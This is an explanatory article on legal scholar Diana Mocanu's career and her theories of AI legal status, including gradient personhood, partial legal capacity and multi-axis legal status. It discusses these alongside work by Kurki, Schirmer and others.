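# Diana Mocanu: career and work on the legal status of AI

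## Career: from Iași to Louvain and Helsinki

Diana Mădălina Mocanu is a legal scholar who studies how the law should classify artificial intelligence. She is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki's Faculty of Law and, according to the university's *People* page, leads a research strand there on artificial and group agency. Her main claim is that lawyers do not have to choose between treating an AI system as a person or as a thing, because legal status can vary in degree and in kind. She is not the Romanian Olympic swimmer of the same name.

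### Persons, things and the status question

In law, a "person" is any entity that can hold rights and duties of its own, whether or not it is human. Visa Kurki, the legal philosopher who leads the Helsinki project in which Mocanu works, describes two established kinds in *Legal Personhood* (2023): natural persons, who are human beings who have been born, and artificial persons, such as limited companies and states. On the traditional view, everything is either a person or a thing, and never both. A thing is something that persons can own, use and answer for.

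The law treats a company as a person because people find this useful. Kurki gives the example of Mary, who starts a veterinary practice and wants to keep its assets and debts apart from her own. She sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., which gives her two legal "masks", and she can sign contracts and own property through either. Mary Inc. has no mind or feelings, and the arrangement works without them. Mocanu (2022) notes in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that the usual account of artificial persons is similarly practical, in that they serve some human interest more effectively. Consciousness and similar properties have traditionally mattered only for natural persons.

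The dogs that Mary treats have a weaker legal position than her company. Dogs can suffer, and animal welfare laws protect them from some kinds of maltreatment. But somebody owns them, they cannot be parties to a contract, and in a typical Western legal system nobody can go to court in their name. Kurki compares animals with a human infant, Mari, who understands contracts no better than a dog does. Mari can still own property, and nobody can own her. Others can make contracts in her name, and a representative can sue on her behalf if someone injures her. Mental ability alone cannot explain why the law treats Mari and the company as persons and a dog as a thing, because the company has no mind and the dog may be cleverer than Mari.

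The law has not always kept persons and things fully separate. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War were property for most purposes, yet criminal courts could try and convict them as persons. An outlaw in medieval England or Sweden lost all rights but did not become anybody's property. Kurki uses cases like these to argue against the traditional view. He also thinks welfare laws already give animals some rights. If they do, then some legal things hold rights, which the usual definition of a person rules out.

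That definition is especially strong in civil law, the family of legal systems on the European continent. Kurki remarks that students there often learn legal personhood simply as the capacity to have rights, which an entity either has or lacks. Mocanu trained in two civil-law countries, Romania and Belgium, and much of her work tries to loosen that all-or-nothing idea within that tradition.

The "status question" is what an AI system is in law. The possible answers Mocanu lists are a sophisticated thing, a legal person somewhat like a human being or a corporation, and a member of some new category. AI systems are hard to classify because most accounts attribute to them features that a hammer lacks, chiefly autonomy and the ability to adapt and learn. But Mocanu accepts that current systems do not fully show the features that usually lead lawyers to credit an entity with interests of its own.

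The words "person" and "thing" each stand for what Mocanu calls a "legal regime", the set of rules that applies once a judge uses the word. That set of rules is an entity's legal status. She adapts an old joke about a jurist who, when bitten by a dog, does not scream but considers whether the conditions for liability are met. In her version, the dog is Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. If Spot is a thing, the injured jurist has to find a person who answers for it, perhaps its maker or operator. If Spot were a person, the jurist could in principle bring the claim against Spot, though that would be of little use unless Spot had something to pay with.

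People might want to make an AI system a legal person for two kinds of reasons. One is that the system deserves it because it has interests or moral standing of its own. The other is that it would help people, for example by closing gaps in responsibility when a machine causes harm. Kurki observes that legal writers mostly argue from the second kind, while philosophers have taken more interest in the first. In her 2022 article, Mocanu stays out of the debate over whether AI systems are moral agents or deserve moral concern, and treats law as something people make. In 2023, Kurki described legal personhood for AI as mostly a theoretical idea.

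### From European law to a thesis on AI

Mocanu came to the legal status of AI from European law. She completed a master's degree in European law at Alexandru Ioan Cuza University in Iași, Romania, in 2017, according to her UCLouvain profile. Her article "AI in the EU: A Legal Odyssey" appeared in the university's law annals in 2018, when European lawyers were still debating a 2017 European Parliament resolution that had raised the idea of legal personality for robots.

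She then moved to Belgium as a doctoral researcher at UCLouvain, the French-speaking Catholic university in Louvain-la-Neuve. She held a FRESH fellowship, from a Belgian fund for research in the humanities and social sciences, and worked at the university's Centre for Philosophy of Law. Her doctoral work suited this setting. She asked what the categories behind existing legal rules are for and whether they could be different, whereas a specialist in European law might ask which of those rules cover a given AI product.

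Mocanu also supervised a master's thesis in the academic year 2020–2021, jointly with Christophe Lazaro, a professor at Louvain. In the thesis, *Intelligence artificielle et Personnalité Juridique*, Lange (2021) considered whether Belgian and European law should create a personal status for AI systems. Lange examined two areas where AI strains existing rules, intellectual property and liability for harm outside contracts, and then four options: the personality of a human being, that of a company, a new kind of personality, or none. Mocanu joined partway through, and Lange thanks her in the acknowledgements for invaluable help in the last stretch.

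Her own thesis already had its title by June 2021, when she presented "Beyond persons and things" at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, held in São Paulo and online. That November, at a conference in Namur, she took a different approach. In *Negotiating the legal status of artificial intelligence systems in future societies* (Mocanu, 2021), she proposed negotiation as the way to reach the best answer to the status question, and set out who the parties would be and which terms they would have to settle. She hoped to turn a seemingly unresolvable theoretical debate into a practical problem of procedure.

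Negotiation makes sense here only if people decide legal status rather than discover it. Mocanu took up this premise in her 2022 article, where she argued that calling an AI system a thing is as much a decision as calling it a person. This gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that "thing" is the neutral default, though it does not show that "thing" is the wrong decision.

UCLouvain lists eight talks by Mocanu in 2022, two of them on a single day in May. Several presented much the same subject as her thesis, to doctoral students in Louvain-la-Neuve, an online symposium of the Max Planck Law network, and a conference in Uppsala on rights for non-humans. In August she spoke in Helsinki, at a conference on the philosophy of robots, under the title "Humans With, Not Versus Robots". On 9 November she gave an hour's talk in the digital law series of the European Law Institute, an association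 of judges, practising lawyers and academics that works on the development of European law. The programme, the European Law Institute's *The legal status of artificial intelligence* (2022), lists her as the only speaker, with the law professors Christoph Busch and Alberto De Franceschi as moderators.

Mocanu completed the doctorate in 2024 with the thesis "Beyond Persons and Things", which is about the status of AI systems in EU law. Her main publications, in order, are these:

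| Year | Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "AI in the EU: A Legal Odyssey" | Law annals of Alexandru Ioan Cuza University |
| 2021 | Article on a Louvain research group, with Luc Desaunettes | *Annales de Droit de Louvain* |
| 2021 | "Negotiating the Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Future Societies" | Conference volume, Larcier, Brussels |
| 2022 | "Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems" | *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* |
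| 2022 | "Au-delà les personnes et les choses" ("Beyond persons and things") | Law review of the University of Liège |
| 2023 | "EU Consumer Law Meets Digital Twins", with Anne-Lise Sibony | *Revue européenne de droit de la consommation* |
| 2024 | "Beyond Persons and Things" | Doctoral thesis, UCLouvain |
| 2026 | "Des objets aux sujets de droit et au-delà" ("From objects to subjects of law and beyond"), with Pierre Walckiers | *Droit & Philosophie* |

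A 2025 book chapter is related to Mocanu's thesis and to her 2026 article, in which she extends her argument from personhood to legal status in general.

Only a small part of this work is about something other than the legal status of AI. The article with Sibony, a professor of European law at Louvain, is about how EU consumer law applies to digital twins, which are computer models of a particular object or person that use data from the original. The 2021 article with Desaunettes presents a group that studies data, robotics and AI in relation to law and society. In May 2022, at a conference in Oñati, Spain, on constitutions under pressure from the pandemic, Mocanu discussed whether health technology helps or threatens fundamental rights.

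### LEGACY and the question of who can act in law

In Helsinki, Mocanu works on a related problem, legal agency, as part of the project Agency in Law (LEGACY). The University of Helsinki's *Research* page defines legal agency as the capacity to bear responsibility and to perform legally valid acts. Making a binding contract is one such act.

A legal person can lack legal agency. A newborn is a legal person with rights, but cannot make a binding decision or be held responsible for one. The same is true of the river in New Zealand that has the status of a legal person. Kurki discusses both cases in the University of Helsinki's article *Defining legal agency*, and points out that human beings have to act for the river, as they do for the baby. Saying that an AI system should be a legal person therefore doesn't settle whether it should be able to act in law by itself.

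Kurki, associate professor of jurisprudence at Helsinki, leads the project. The European Research Council, the EU's funding body for basic research, is paying for it with a starting grant of €1,496,595 for 2024 to 2028, according to the *Agency in Law* entry on Forskning.fi, the Finnish research database.

The project examines the idea that agents in law are highly rational human individuals, which its members call "Liberal Agency." According to CORDIS's *Rethinking legal agency and challenging norms*, the EU's record of the project, Western law has relied on this idea since the nineteenth century, and it has excluded people with cognitive disabilities, animals and AI systems. But the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to treat disabled people as agents, and many now receive support in making decisions that a guardian would once have made for them.

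Kurki complains that researchers on AI, disability and animals are having similar conversations without knowing of one another's work. LEGACY is meant to bring them together. One part, under the postdoctoral researcher Daniel Dodds Berger, traces the history of Liberal Agency. Three case studies follow, on individual human beings, animals, and AI systems and groups. The project is to end with a general theory of legal agency.

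Mocanu is in charge of the study of AI systems and groups. Liberal Agency is modelled on the individual human being, which excludes companies because they are collectives and AI systems because they are not human. Yet companies make contracts and pay damages every day. If a group can do this, being human cannot be a strict requirement for acting in law. The comparison is limited, since a company acts through human beings and an autonomous AI system is meant to be able to act without them.

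Kurki says the project's work on AI focuses less on self-determination than on responsibility and on "whether AI might one day be recognised as a fully-fledged legal representative". A person can already appoint another person to make agreements for them. This raises the questions of whether they could appoint an AI system instead, and whether such a system should be free to trade on a stock exchange as an independent agent. These questions are narrower than whether AI deserves rights, and probably easier for a court or a legislature to use.

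Kurki disagrees with theorists who would count storms as agents because of their effects, since nobody can hold a storm to account in any way that matters legally. On that test, an AI system would be an agent only if the law could hold it responsible. Causing harm or doing useful work would not be enough.

In 2022, two years before the project began, Mocanu published an article that built on Kurki's theory of legal personhood and suggested changes to it. The two are thus close in outlook, so when they agree, their views are not independent support for a claim. In September 2025 both commented on a paper by Karl Reimer about legal personhood for AI systems, according to a University of Helsinki workshop programme (2025). Two weeks later the project held another workshop, on AI personhood, agency and responsibility, which is listed on the University of Helsinki's *Workshops* page.

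The university does not give a starting date for Mocanu's post. The most recent dated statement of her positions is an author's note from April 2026 in *Métamorphoses du (sujet de) droit*, the journal issue edited by Djordjevic and Raptopoulos (2026) that contains her article with Walckiers. The note describes her as a postdoctoral researcher on LEGACY in Helsinki and a scientific collaborator of the Centre for Philosophy of Law, her old department in Louvain.

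## The 2022 argument that legal personhood comes in degrees

Mocanu's article "Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems" came out in January 2022. It is a conceptual argument, although the journal labelled it a systematic review. Mocanu uses Kurki's theory of what a legal person is to examine a proposal for AI by the German law professor Jan-Erik Schirmer, and then suggests a change to Kurki's theory.

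### Why Kurki rejects the usual definition

Kurki uses the term "Orthodox View" for the usual definition of a legal person as whoever has or can have rights and duties. His objection starts from what a right is. In the central sense of the word, a right corresponds to somebody's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right to the money. Legal philosophers disagree about why. On the interest theory, Ali has the right because Maria's duty serves his interests. On the will theory, he has it because he controls the duty and can either enforce it or release Maria from it.

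If a person is anyone who has rights, neither the interest theory nor the will theory gives the correct list of persons. The interest theory would include animals, because welfare laws serve their interests. The will theory would exclude infants, because they cannot enforce or waive rights. Kurki keeps both theories of rights and the common beliefs about who is a person, but rejects the definition of a person as anyone who has rights.

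He thinks falling back on a mere capacity for rights does not help much, because that idea comes from private law and makes little sense outside it. He imagines a woman, Solveig, who can own property and make contracts, but anyone may hit or kill her without consequences. It would be strange to call her a legal person.

The same problem would come up with robots. Kurki (2019) imagines a Robot Welfare Act in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, the book chapter that Mocanu's discussion of AI draws on. The Act forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots because people think the robots feel pain. If the robots matter for their own sake, the Act gives them rights. Kurki doubts that the Act makes them persons, since people could still own them, as they own dogs. He thinks they probably would be persons if nobody could own them and an attempt to shut one down counted as attempted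 homicide.

His alternative is the bundle theory, under which personhood is a cluster of separable legal positions, or "incidents". No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. The passive incidents, which require no action from their holder, include protection of life and body, owning property, not being property, and access to the courts. The active incidents are the power to exercise one's rights without a representative, for instance by signing a contract, and legal responsibility for one's actions. An infant has only the passive incidents, while most adults have both kinds.

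Continental lawyers already know a similar distinction. Mocanu matches passive personhood with the French *capacité de jouissance*, the capacity to have rights, and active personhood with *capacité d'exercice*, the capacity to use them. This lets her apply the theory to civil-law doctrine, although it was written largely in the terms of English-language legal philosophy.

Kurki separates three contexts for AI personhood, which concern whether a system has "ultimate value", meaning that it matters for its own sake, whether the law could hold it responsible, and whether it could act in commerce. Only a system with ultimate value could be a purely passive person, like an infant. Any other system would have to bear duties or exercise legal powers to be a legal person, which Kurki does not think would require consciousness. A business can sensibly make a contract with an AI system if it can rely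 on the system to adjust its behaviour to the contract. The threat of being disabled could deter a system from breaking the law, even if it had no wish to survive, because it could not reach its goals once disabled.

Mocanu complains that this account leaves unexplained why ultimate value should matter for legal status, and just moves the question into ethics. But Kurki argues that people can owe duties only to beings that matter for their own sake, so without such value there is normally nobody to hold the right. He does make an exception. If an AI system ran a foundation for preserving an old manuscript, he thinks it could hold rights as the foundation's administrator, and would lose them when a newer system replaced it. The value in that case comes from the people who wanted the manuscript preserved.

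### Partial legal capacity

Legal personality could close the gaps in responsibility that autonomous systems leave, but Schirmer (2019) warns in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* of a "humanization trap". The law presumes that a person has the usual rights, and anyone who wants to withhold one has to justify it. If a legislature made robots persons so that they could pay damages, it would have to justify denying them employment protection and constitutional rights.

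Schirmer proposes *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, a status that has existed in German law since the 1930s. An entity with this status has legal capacity only where specific rules give it. For example, a company that is not yet registered can hire staff and buy what it needs to get started, but it can't do anything that requires registration. This reverses the burden of justification, because the entity starts with no capacities and somebody has to show why its function calls for each one. Schirmer thinks AI systems currently function as "sophisticated servants". An autonomous car drives for its passenger, and a trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it. He therefore argues that they should have the capacities a servant needs, for example in forming contracts. He claims only that this would gain time, not that it is the best possible solution.

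The idea that legal personhood comes in degrees grew out of criticism of the older two-level model of legal capacity, which did not fit the way legal systems treated minors, or had treated women and slaves. Mocanu notes, following Schirmer, that the view of legal capacity as plural and dependent on specific rules later served to justify taking rights away from the Jewish population step by step before the Second World War. The doctrine survived in court judgments about the unborn and about companies still being formed.

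Schirmer's safeguard is that partial capacity works by adding rights, but whether it does depends on where the entity starts. It would add rights for a machine, which starts with no legal capacity, but the same doctrine took rights away from German Jews, who had started with full capacity. Partial capacity is therefore safe only alongside a fixed minimum for human beings, which Mocanu keeps in her version.

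Mocanu adds examples from Romanian and Belgian law. In Romania, a company awaiting registration can acquire rights and take on duties, but only as far as its valid creation requires. In Belgium, founders who rent an office for a company that does not exist yet are personally liable until the company is formed and takes over the contract. Both examples involve entities "in the making", which a trading program is not. Homeowners' associations, which Mocanu also mentions, are a closer comparison because their limited capacity is not just a step towards registration. In *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, Gruber describes partial capacity as an intermediate stage in the gradual development of legal capacity, which gives some reason to doubt that an intermediate status for AI would be permanent.

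Another question is who decides what an entity's function is. A company's articles of association state its function, but Mocanu observes that they are usually so broad that hardly any act falls outside them. She thinks an AI system's function is largely built into it, and suggests recording it in a register to prevent abuse. That would work well for a program that only trades shares, but would be much harder for a general-purpose language model, which one customer may use for bookkeeping and another for legal advice. The register would probably have to list uses of the model instead of the model itself.

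### An inference in both directions

Mocanu uses Kurki's theory and Schirmer's proposal to support each other. She argues that partial capacity can work for AI only if personhood is a cluster, because an all-or-nothing status cannot be held in part. If partial capacity does suit AI systems, she takes this flexibility as further confirmation of the cluster view. Partial capacity might then be personhood, "albeit as a smaller bundle".

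This is not quite circular, because German courts recognised partial capacity long before Kurki wrote, and a theory of personhood gains some support from fitting it. But Schirmer is still trying to show that partial capacity suits AI systems, so that claim can't yet count for much as evidence.

The claim that partial capacity makes sense "only if" personhood is a cluster is harder to defend. Schirmer contrasts partial capacity with legal personality. A traditional lawyer could agree with him, keep personhood as all or nothing, and say that an unregistered company is a legal subject but not a person. Kurki later made room for something like this by using "legal subject" for anything that holds rights or duties and "legal person" for a narrower group. It is also possible to speak of bundles without Kurki's theory. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor treat personality as a doctrinal category that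 holds bundles of rights together in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*. Mocanu concludes, a little more carefully, that anyone who accepts partial capacity for AI must accept the bundle theory or at least the idea that personhood is a cluster.

Other scholars reject even that idea. Hermansson (2023), in *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*, argues that the cluster view is untenable because the law in force does not structure personhood that way. Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham*, thinks a simpler definition would do, on which a legal person is whoever holds fundamental rights. These are strong protections of basic interests that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. On this definition infants are persons, while animals and slaves are not, which matches what most lawyers believe. Fasel also suggests that there may be several kinds of legal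 personhood, rather than the one complicated kind Kurki describes. Partial capacity could be one of them, so it would fit Fasel's account about as well as Kurki's.

### From bundle to gradient

Mocanu's own proposal begins with the sorites, or paradox of the heap. If you take one grain of sand from a heap, you still have a heap, yet if you keep going you will eventually have a single grain. Incidents raise the same difficulty. If removing one incident never turns a person into a non-person, it is hard to say how an entity could ever lose its personhood, and any fixed minimum looks arbitrary. Kurki admits that his concept has "fuzzy boundaries". Folková (2024) points out in *Beyond Dualism(s)* that he gives no clear minimum number of incidents, and answers instead that incidents serve their purpose in society only when they are connected.

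Mocanu thinks the word "bundle" is part of the problem, since it suggests a random collection of things tied together. She prefers "gradient" and compares personhood to the colour models that screens and printers use. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, and changing the amount of any one gives a different colour. Similarly, an entity's legal position depends on which incidents it has as well as how many. It can be a person for some purposes and not others.

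Mocanu takes the idea of a gradient from a reading of the seventeenth-century English philosopher Anne Conway, according to which some creatures are more of a person than others. She relies on this reading only lightly. She says that research on it is still under way, and one of her two references for it is a news story from a university philosophy department.

On the reading of Conway that Mocanu cites, creatures lie along one scale, from less of a person to more. Colours vary in several ways at once, so it often makes no sense to rank one above another. Legal persons are more like colours. The law protects an infant's body, while a company has no body to protect but can make contracts through its officers, which an infant cannot do. Neither is more of a person than the other. Mocanu needs the colour model because earlier in the article she is wary of ranking entities by how closely they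 resemble human beings.

Under her gradient, lawmakers can add or remove most incidents, but they cannot deprive human beings of their human rights, and there are some rights that people cannot give up even if they want to. She rejects the view that anything at all can be a legal person. She argues that if the law could stretch the status without limit, the status would become meaningless and would no longer protect anyone or help them take part in legal life.

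### An illustration: a trading program

Kurki and Mocanu both mention investment banks that use software to buy and sell shares faster than any human could. Lawyers commonly ask whether such a program is a tool, a representative or a legal person. Kurki thinks this conflates two questions: how far the program's assets and debts are separate from the bank's, and how far the law attributes decisions to the program itself.

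The table applies his incidents to an imaginary program. The last column shows one possible design for a limited legal person, and a legislature could choose others.

| Incident | Tool | Representative | Limited legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | No | No | No |
| Benefiting from contracts | No, the bank benefits | No, the bank benefits | Yes, from its own trades |
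| Owning property | No | Only if it can owe damages | Yes, a trading fund |
| Not being property | No | No | Only if the bank gives up control for good |
| Access to the courts | No | Only if it can owe damages | Yes, over its own trades |
| Counting as a victim of crime or other legal harm | No | No | Yes, for losses to the fund |
| Making contracts | No, each trade is the bank's act | Yes, in the bank's name | Yes, in its own name |
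| Legal responsibility | No | Perhaps, for exceeding its authority | Yes, up to the value of the fund |

Suppose the bank has authorised the program to buy up to €1 million of a certain share. The program misreads its instructions and agrees to buy €5 million worth, and the shares fall in value to €2 million. If the program is a tool, the bank has to pay and loses €3 million. If it is a representative, the bank may be able to refuse the purchase because the program exceeded its authority. The seller would then keep the shares and bear the €3 million loss, unless it can claim against the program. If the program is a limited legal person with a fund of €2 million, it owes €5 million and has €4 million, including the shares. The seller loses €1 million and the fund loses its €2 million.

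The program has the same abilities and makes the same mistake in each case. Its legal status affects only who bears the loss, so that status can matter a great deal even if the program has no interests of its own.

The last column also leaves open when the program would really be a person. Suppose the bank sets up a subsidiary for the program to run, but can close the subsidiary at any time. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with until the owner took it back. The owner's liability was limited to the fund's value. He concludes that the subsidiary would be an extension of the bank's personhood. The result would be different if the bank gave up control permanently. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that US law may already allow this. A founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then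 withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Kurki does not vouch for this reading of US law, but agrees that the program would be a legal person under such an arrangement.

Kurki's answer depends mostly on a single incident, freedom from ownership, although no incident is supposed to be necessary. On Mocanu's approach, the program that runs the subsidiary could already be a person for the purpose of trading, and would gain a greater degree of personhood when the bank gave up control. The practical difference is small. Kurki accepts that the subsidiary shows some features of personhood, and he and Mocanu could agree on every entry in the table while disagreeing about when to use the word "person".

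### Does the gradient solve the heap problem?

The heap problem doesn't matter for many legal questions. A court deciding whether the trading program can sue needs to know whether the program has that particular incident, not how much of a person it is. The same is true of Kurki's bundle, so this is no reason to prefer a gradient.

The heap problem returns when a rule uses the word "person". If a statute offers compensation to "any person" who suffers a loss, a judge has to decide whether a program with six of the eight incidents in the table qualifies. A judge can use a gradient to see where the program stands, but not to decide where the cutoff should be. Mocanu allows for a threshold and says that there may be sufficient conditions for passing it, though no necessary ones, but she does not say what the sufficient conditions are. The heap problem therefore applies to the threshold. The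 comparison with colour doesn't solve it, because a strip that shades gradually from red to orange is a standard example of the same puzzle, with no obvious point at which red stops even if every shade is described in exact numbers.

A legislature could choose a threshold, as it does when it makes people adults on their eighteenth birthday. This would fit Mocanu's view that people decide legal status. But she criticises the bundle theory because its threshold "seems rather arbitrary", and the same criticism would apply to a threshold chosen this way.

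The gradient also probably adds little to a cluster theory that already allows degrees. Before Mocanu wrote, Kurki had described legal personality as "not binary but rather a matter of degree" in his chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights*. Folková reads the bundle theory in the same way, as a range from full to purely passive personhood. Kurki also divides the incidents into active and passive, so the idea that their kind matters as well as their number is not new either. As an account of what personhood is, the gradient mostly presents Kurki's theory more clearly.

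Mocanu contributes more on how to choose the incidents. She finds that the bundle theory leaves the relation between purpose, function and legal powers unclear, and proposes function as the link between a general purpose and the specific powers that serve it. By function she means what people have a system do for them, not what it is technically able to do. A legislature could use this to choose incidents for the trading program, which needs the power to make contracts but not protection of its body. Her comparison with Romanian, Belgian and German company law is also useful because it shows continental lawyers that their own systems already contain partial forms of legal capacity.

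*Legal Personhood and Artificial Intelligence*, Ethics Press' notice for a book by Kevin Crow planned for July 2027, objects more broadly that several proposals, including "gradient" personhood, all assume personhood is a single thing. The notice does not name Mocanu, and its objection would fit a gradient with one scale but hardly fits hers. Crow's alternative, a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can take apart and reassign, is close to her starting point.

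Mocanu calls her suggestions "incipient ideas" that further research might develop into a theory. She describes personhood as depending on a weighted list of criteria but does not say how much any of them counts. A theory would need to specify the weights, because without them nobody can say whether owning property brings a program nearer to personhood than being able to go to court does.

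## Later work: from personhood to legal status in general

In "Des objets aux sujets de droit et au-delà", a 2026 article for the journal issue that Djordjevic and Raptopoulos edited, Mocanu and Pierre Walckiers treat every legal status as made up of incidents, including the status of things and of entities that are neither persons nor things. If things have incidents too, it matters less how many incidents make a person. Walckiers is a doctoral researcher at Louvain who has also written about "rights of relations" between people and seeds.

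Mocanu had already begun to look beyond personhood in 2022. Her gradient article that January dealt only with personhood, but in May she gave a talk subtitled "personhood, thinghood or otherwise?", which UCLouvain lists among her presentations. The full title of her 2024 thesis, given on the University of Helsinki's *LEGACY team members* page, refers to the "legal status" of AI systems rather than their personhood. According to the later article, she used the gradient in the thesis to describe how things and persons can change, and how lawyers could create categories between or beyond them.

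Her chapter "Degrees of AI Personhood" followed in 2025 in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, a collection edited by Philipp Hacker. Mocanu and Walckiers cite it when discussing proposals to give AI systems a tailored legal personality, often modelled on a limited company or a trust. Personhood therefore remains one option among others in the wider theory.

### From a single scale to several axes

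The method has a precedent in property law. In 1961 the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré broke ownership down into eleven incidents, such as the right to use a thing, and Kurki later did something similar for personhood. Mocanu and Walckiers apply the method to the whole set of rules that makes up an entity's legal status. A car and a kitchen knife are both things, but they have different statuses in this sense because traffic law covers only the car. This lets lawyers ask which incidents an AI system should have without first deciding whether it is a person.

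Marie-Sophie de Clippele, who has studied the law on human remains and cultural heritage, had already proposed a scale that runs from things through commons, personal things, subjects of interest and subjects of law to persons. Mocanu and Walckiers replace this single scale with a space that has several axes, one for each relevant type of incident. They credit the idea to the "multispectral" framework of the political scientist Joshua Gellers, and rework it for civil law because Gellers relies mostly on common law.

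Suppose one axis measures an entity's powers to act in law and another measures its legal protections. A trading program that can make contracts would be high on powers and low on protections. A household robot that the law protects from cruelty would be the other way round. A single scale would have to rank one above the other, a problem that Mocanu's earlier comparison with colours had already avoided. But Mocanu and Walckiers don't name their axes or say how many there are, so nobody can yet use the space to locate a real system.

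*Legal Personhood and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses one axis for the quantity and quality of an entity's rights and obligations and another for the level of the characteristics that courts might consider when granting them. A lawyer could use such a graph to see whether an entity's status is out of proportion to its abilities. In Mocanu's space, by contrast, all the axes measure incidents, and the reasons for granting them come from two separate criteria.

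Such a space can hold many statuses at once, and Mocanu and Walckiers think AI needs several. They start from the EU's legal definition of an AI system, which is roughly an automated system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a program that sorts X-rays and one that negotiates purchases. Yet legal writers have mostly looked for a single status for all AI, usually that of a thing. Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, observes that the EU likewise currently treats even the most advanced AI systems as products, with different levels of risk.

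Other scholars have proposed alternatives. Tomasz Pietrzykowski's "non-personal subjects of law" would have limited, specific rights without being persons. Gunther Teubner and Anna Beckers describe "crowds" in which humans and AI systems act together so closely that the law would deal with them together. Mocanu and Walckiers want options like these to be available alongside the status of thing, so that a system's status can depend on what it can do and how it relates to others.

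They also think a legislature should assign the status in advance. If it doesn't, judges have to reason by analogy from rules written for other situations, and two judges may choose different analogies for similar cases. Giving an AI system its own status would make it a single point to which legal effects attach, and so make the law more predictable.

Their definition of status is not enough to support this argument. If a status is all the rules that apply to an entity, every AI system already has one, and any new rule on product safety changes it. Making an AI system a single point of attribution is a much bigger step, because legal effects would then fall on the system rather than on its maker or user. Clear product rules could make the law predictable without that step. The worry about analogies is a good reason to write specific rules for AI, but it does not show that AI systems should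 stop being legally classed as things.

### Must legal categories match facts outside the law?

The status question is also part of an older dispute between what Mocanu and Walckiers call realism and formalism. (This realism is different from legal realism, which is about how judges decide cases.) Realists think that the law models entities that already exist, and that a legal person should have some quality that makes it fit to be one. They disagree about which quality, and have proposed reason, a soul, consciousness, sensitivity and the ability to communicate.

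Formalists, following the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, treat "person" as a label that carries certain legal consequences. People invented the label, so they can apply it to a company, a river or a spirit without first finding a quality in it that corresponds to personhood.

Realism keeps the law intelligible to the people who live under it. Mocanu and Walckiers compare this to a novel set in an invented world, which has to keep some link with the reader's own world to be understood. But realism can freeze the law in forms that only seem natural. Formalism makes the law easier to change, but lawyers risk losing touch with what they are trying to regulate.

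Mocanu and Walckiers do not take a side. They describe the dispute as a permanent balancing exercise, in which the law can favour stability in one period and change in another, or favour each in different branches at the same time. Their point about branches is the most convincing. Criminal law punishes people partly for what they knew and intended, so courts have good reason to consider whether a defendant has a mind, while company law works without that question. This explains how both views can survive within one legal system. It is less helpful for a new entity, because somebody still has to decide how much the entity's inner workings should matter in each branch.

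### Properties or relations?

Most writers who want an AI system's status to reflect facts about it look to its properties, such as intelligence or autonomy. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, two philosophers of technology, look first at how people relate to the system. Their relational approach borrows from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before ontology, meaning that we owe something to another person as soon as we meet them, before we have any theory of what they are.

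One argument for this approach is that, on Gunkel's account, people first decide how to treat an entity, and claims about what it is follow from those decisions. Someone with a robotic pet, for example, talks to it and strokes it before wondering whether it understands anything. Another argument is the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, so if legal status required proof of it, that proof might never come. People who base legal status on an entity's properties also have trouble explaining why one property should count more than another.

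Legal history also gives the approach some support. Mocanu and Walckiers mention that churches were legal persons in the Middle Ages, whereas several states now class them as sacred things outside ordinary civil law. Their status changed because people wanted the law to do something different with them, not because the buildings had lost some inner quality.

The approach faces serious objections. Levinas was thinking of human beings, and particularly the human face, so it's not obvious that the argument carries over to machines. Barrow complains that the approach gives poor guidance because it seems to need a fresh analysis in every case. Tollon and Naidoo think it makes moral relativism worse. Some relationships are also oppressive. A slave owner related to slaves as property, and anyone who derives a being's standing from how others relate to it needs some further ground for saying that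 the owner was wrong.

Another critic, Herman Tavani, argues that the relational approach understates the role of real properties in these encounters. People respond to a robotic pet partly because it moves and reacts to them. Coeckelbergh accepts that properties matter, but as they appear to people in a social setting. The same humanoid robot may appear as a machine, a tool or a companion. In *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics* (2021), Coeckelbergh also tries to avoid both "naïve instrumentalism", the view that robots are mere tools, and "uncritical posthumanism".

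This goes a good way towards answering Tavani. It helps less with bad relationships, because appearances can mislead, and a company designs many of an AI product's appearances. A chatbot may seem a good friend because it agrees with everything its user says.

Both authors brought relational ideas to the article. In *Humans With, Not Versus Robots* (2022), Mocanu examined the traditional assumption that law is about relationships between humans, which she found in the work of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. She suggested that animals and now robots put this assumption in doubt, and discussed how the law might accommodate relationships of varying closeness between humans and robots. Walckiers's background is in work that is more critical of law itself. *Posthuman and Relational Approaches in Law* (2026) challenges the idea that law is objective, neutral and detached from its social context.

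In their joint article, they call the gradient approach a hybrid because it takes account of relations but treats them as the result of an entity's capacities. On this view, what a system is and what it does are closely linked. A system that can communicate can take part in social life, and its legal status should reflect that.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, who put relations first, would probably not accept this hybrid as a compromise because it puts capacities first again. The hybrid also fits badly with one of the article's own examples, the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which is a legal person. Mocanu and Walckiers mention it among cases where the law tries to protect relationships between people and their surroundings. The river cannot communicate, and its relationship with the people who live along it depends largely on their history and beliefs. The river arguably has other capacities,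 such as sustaining life, which make the relationship possible. But nearly everything people care about has some capacity in that sense, so the link between capacities and relations would no longer help distinguish between entities.

### Two criteria and a method

Mocanu and Walckiers propose two complementary criteria for assigning a legal status to an AI system: the system's salient characteristics and the socially beneficial goals a community hopes to achieve by assigning that status.

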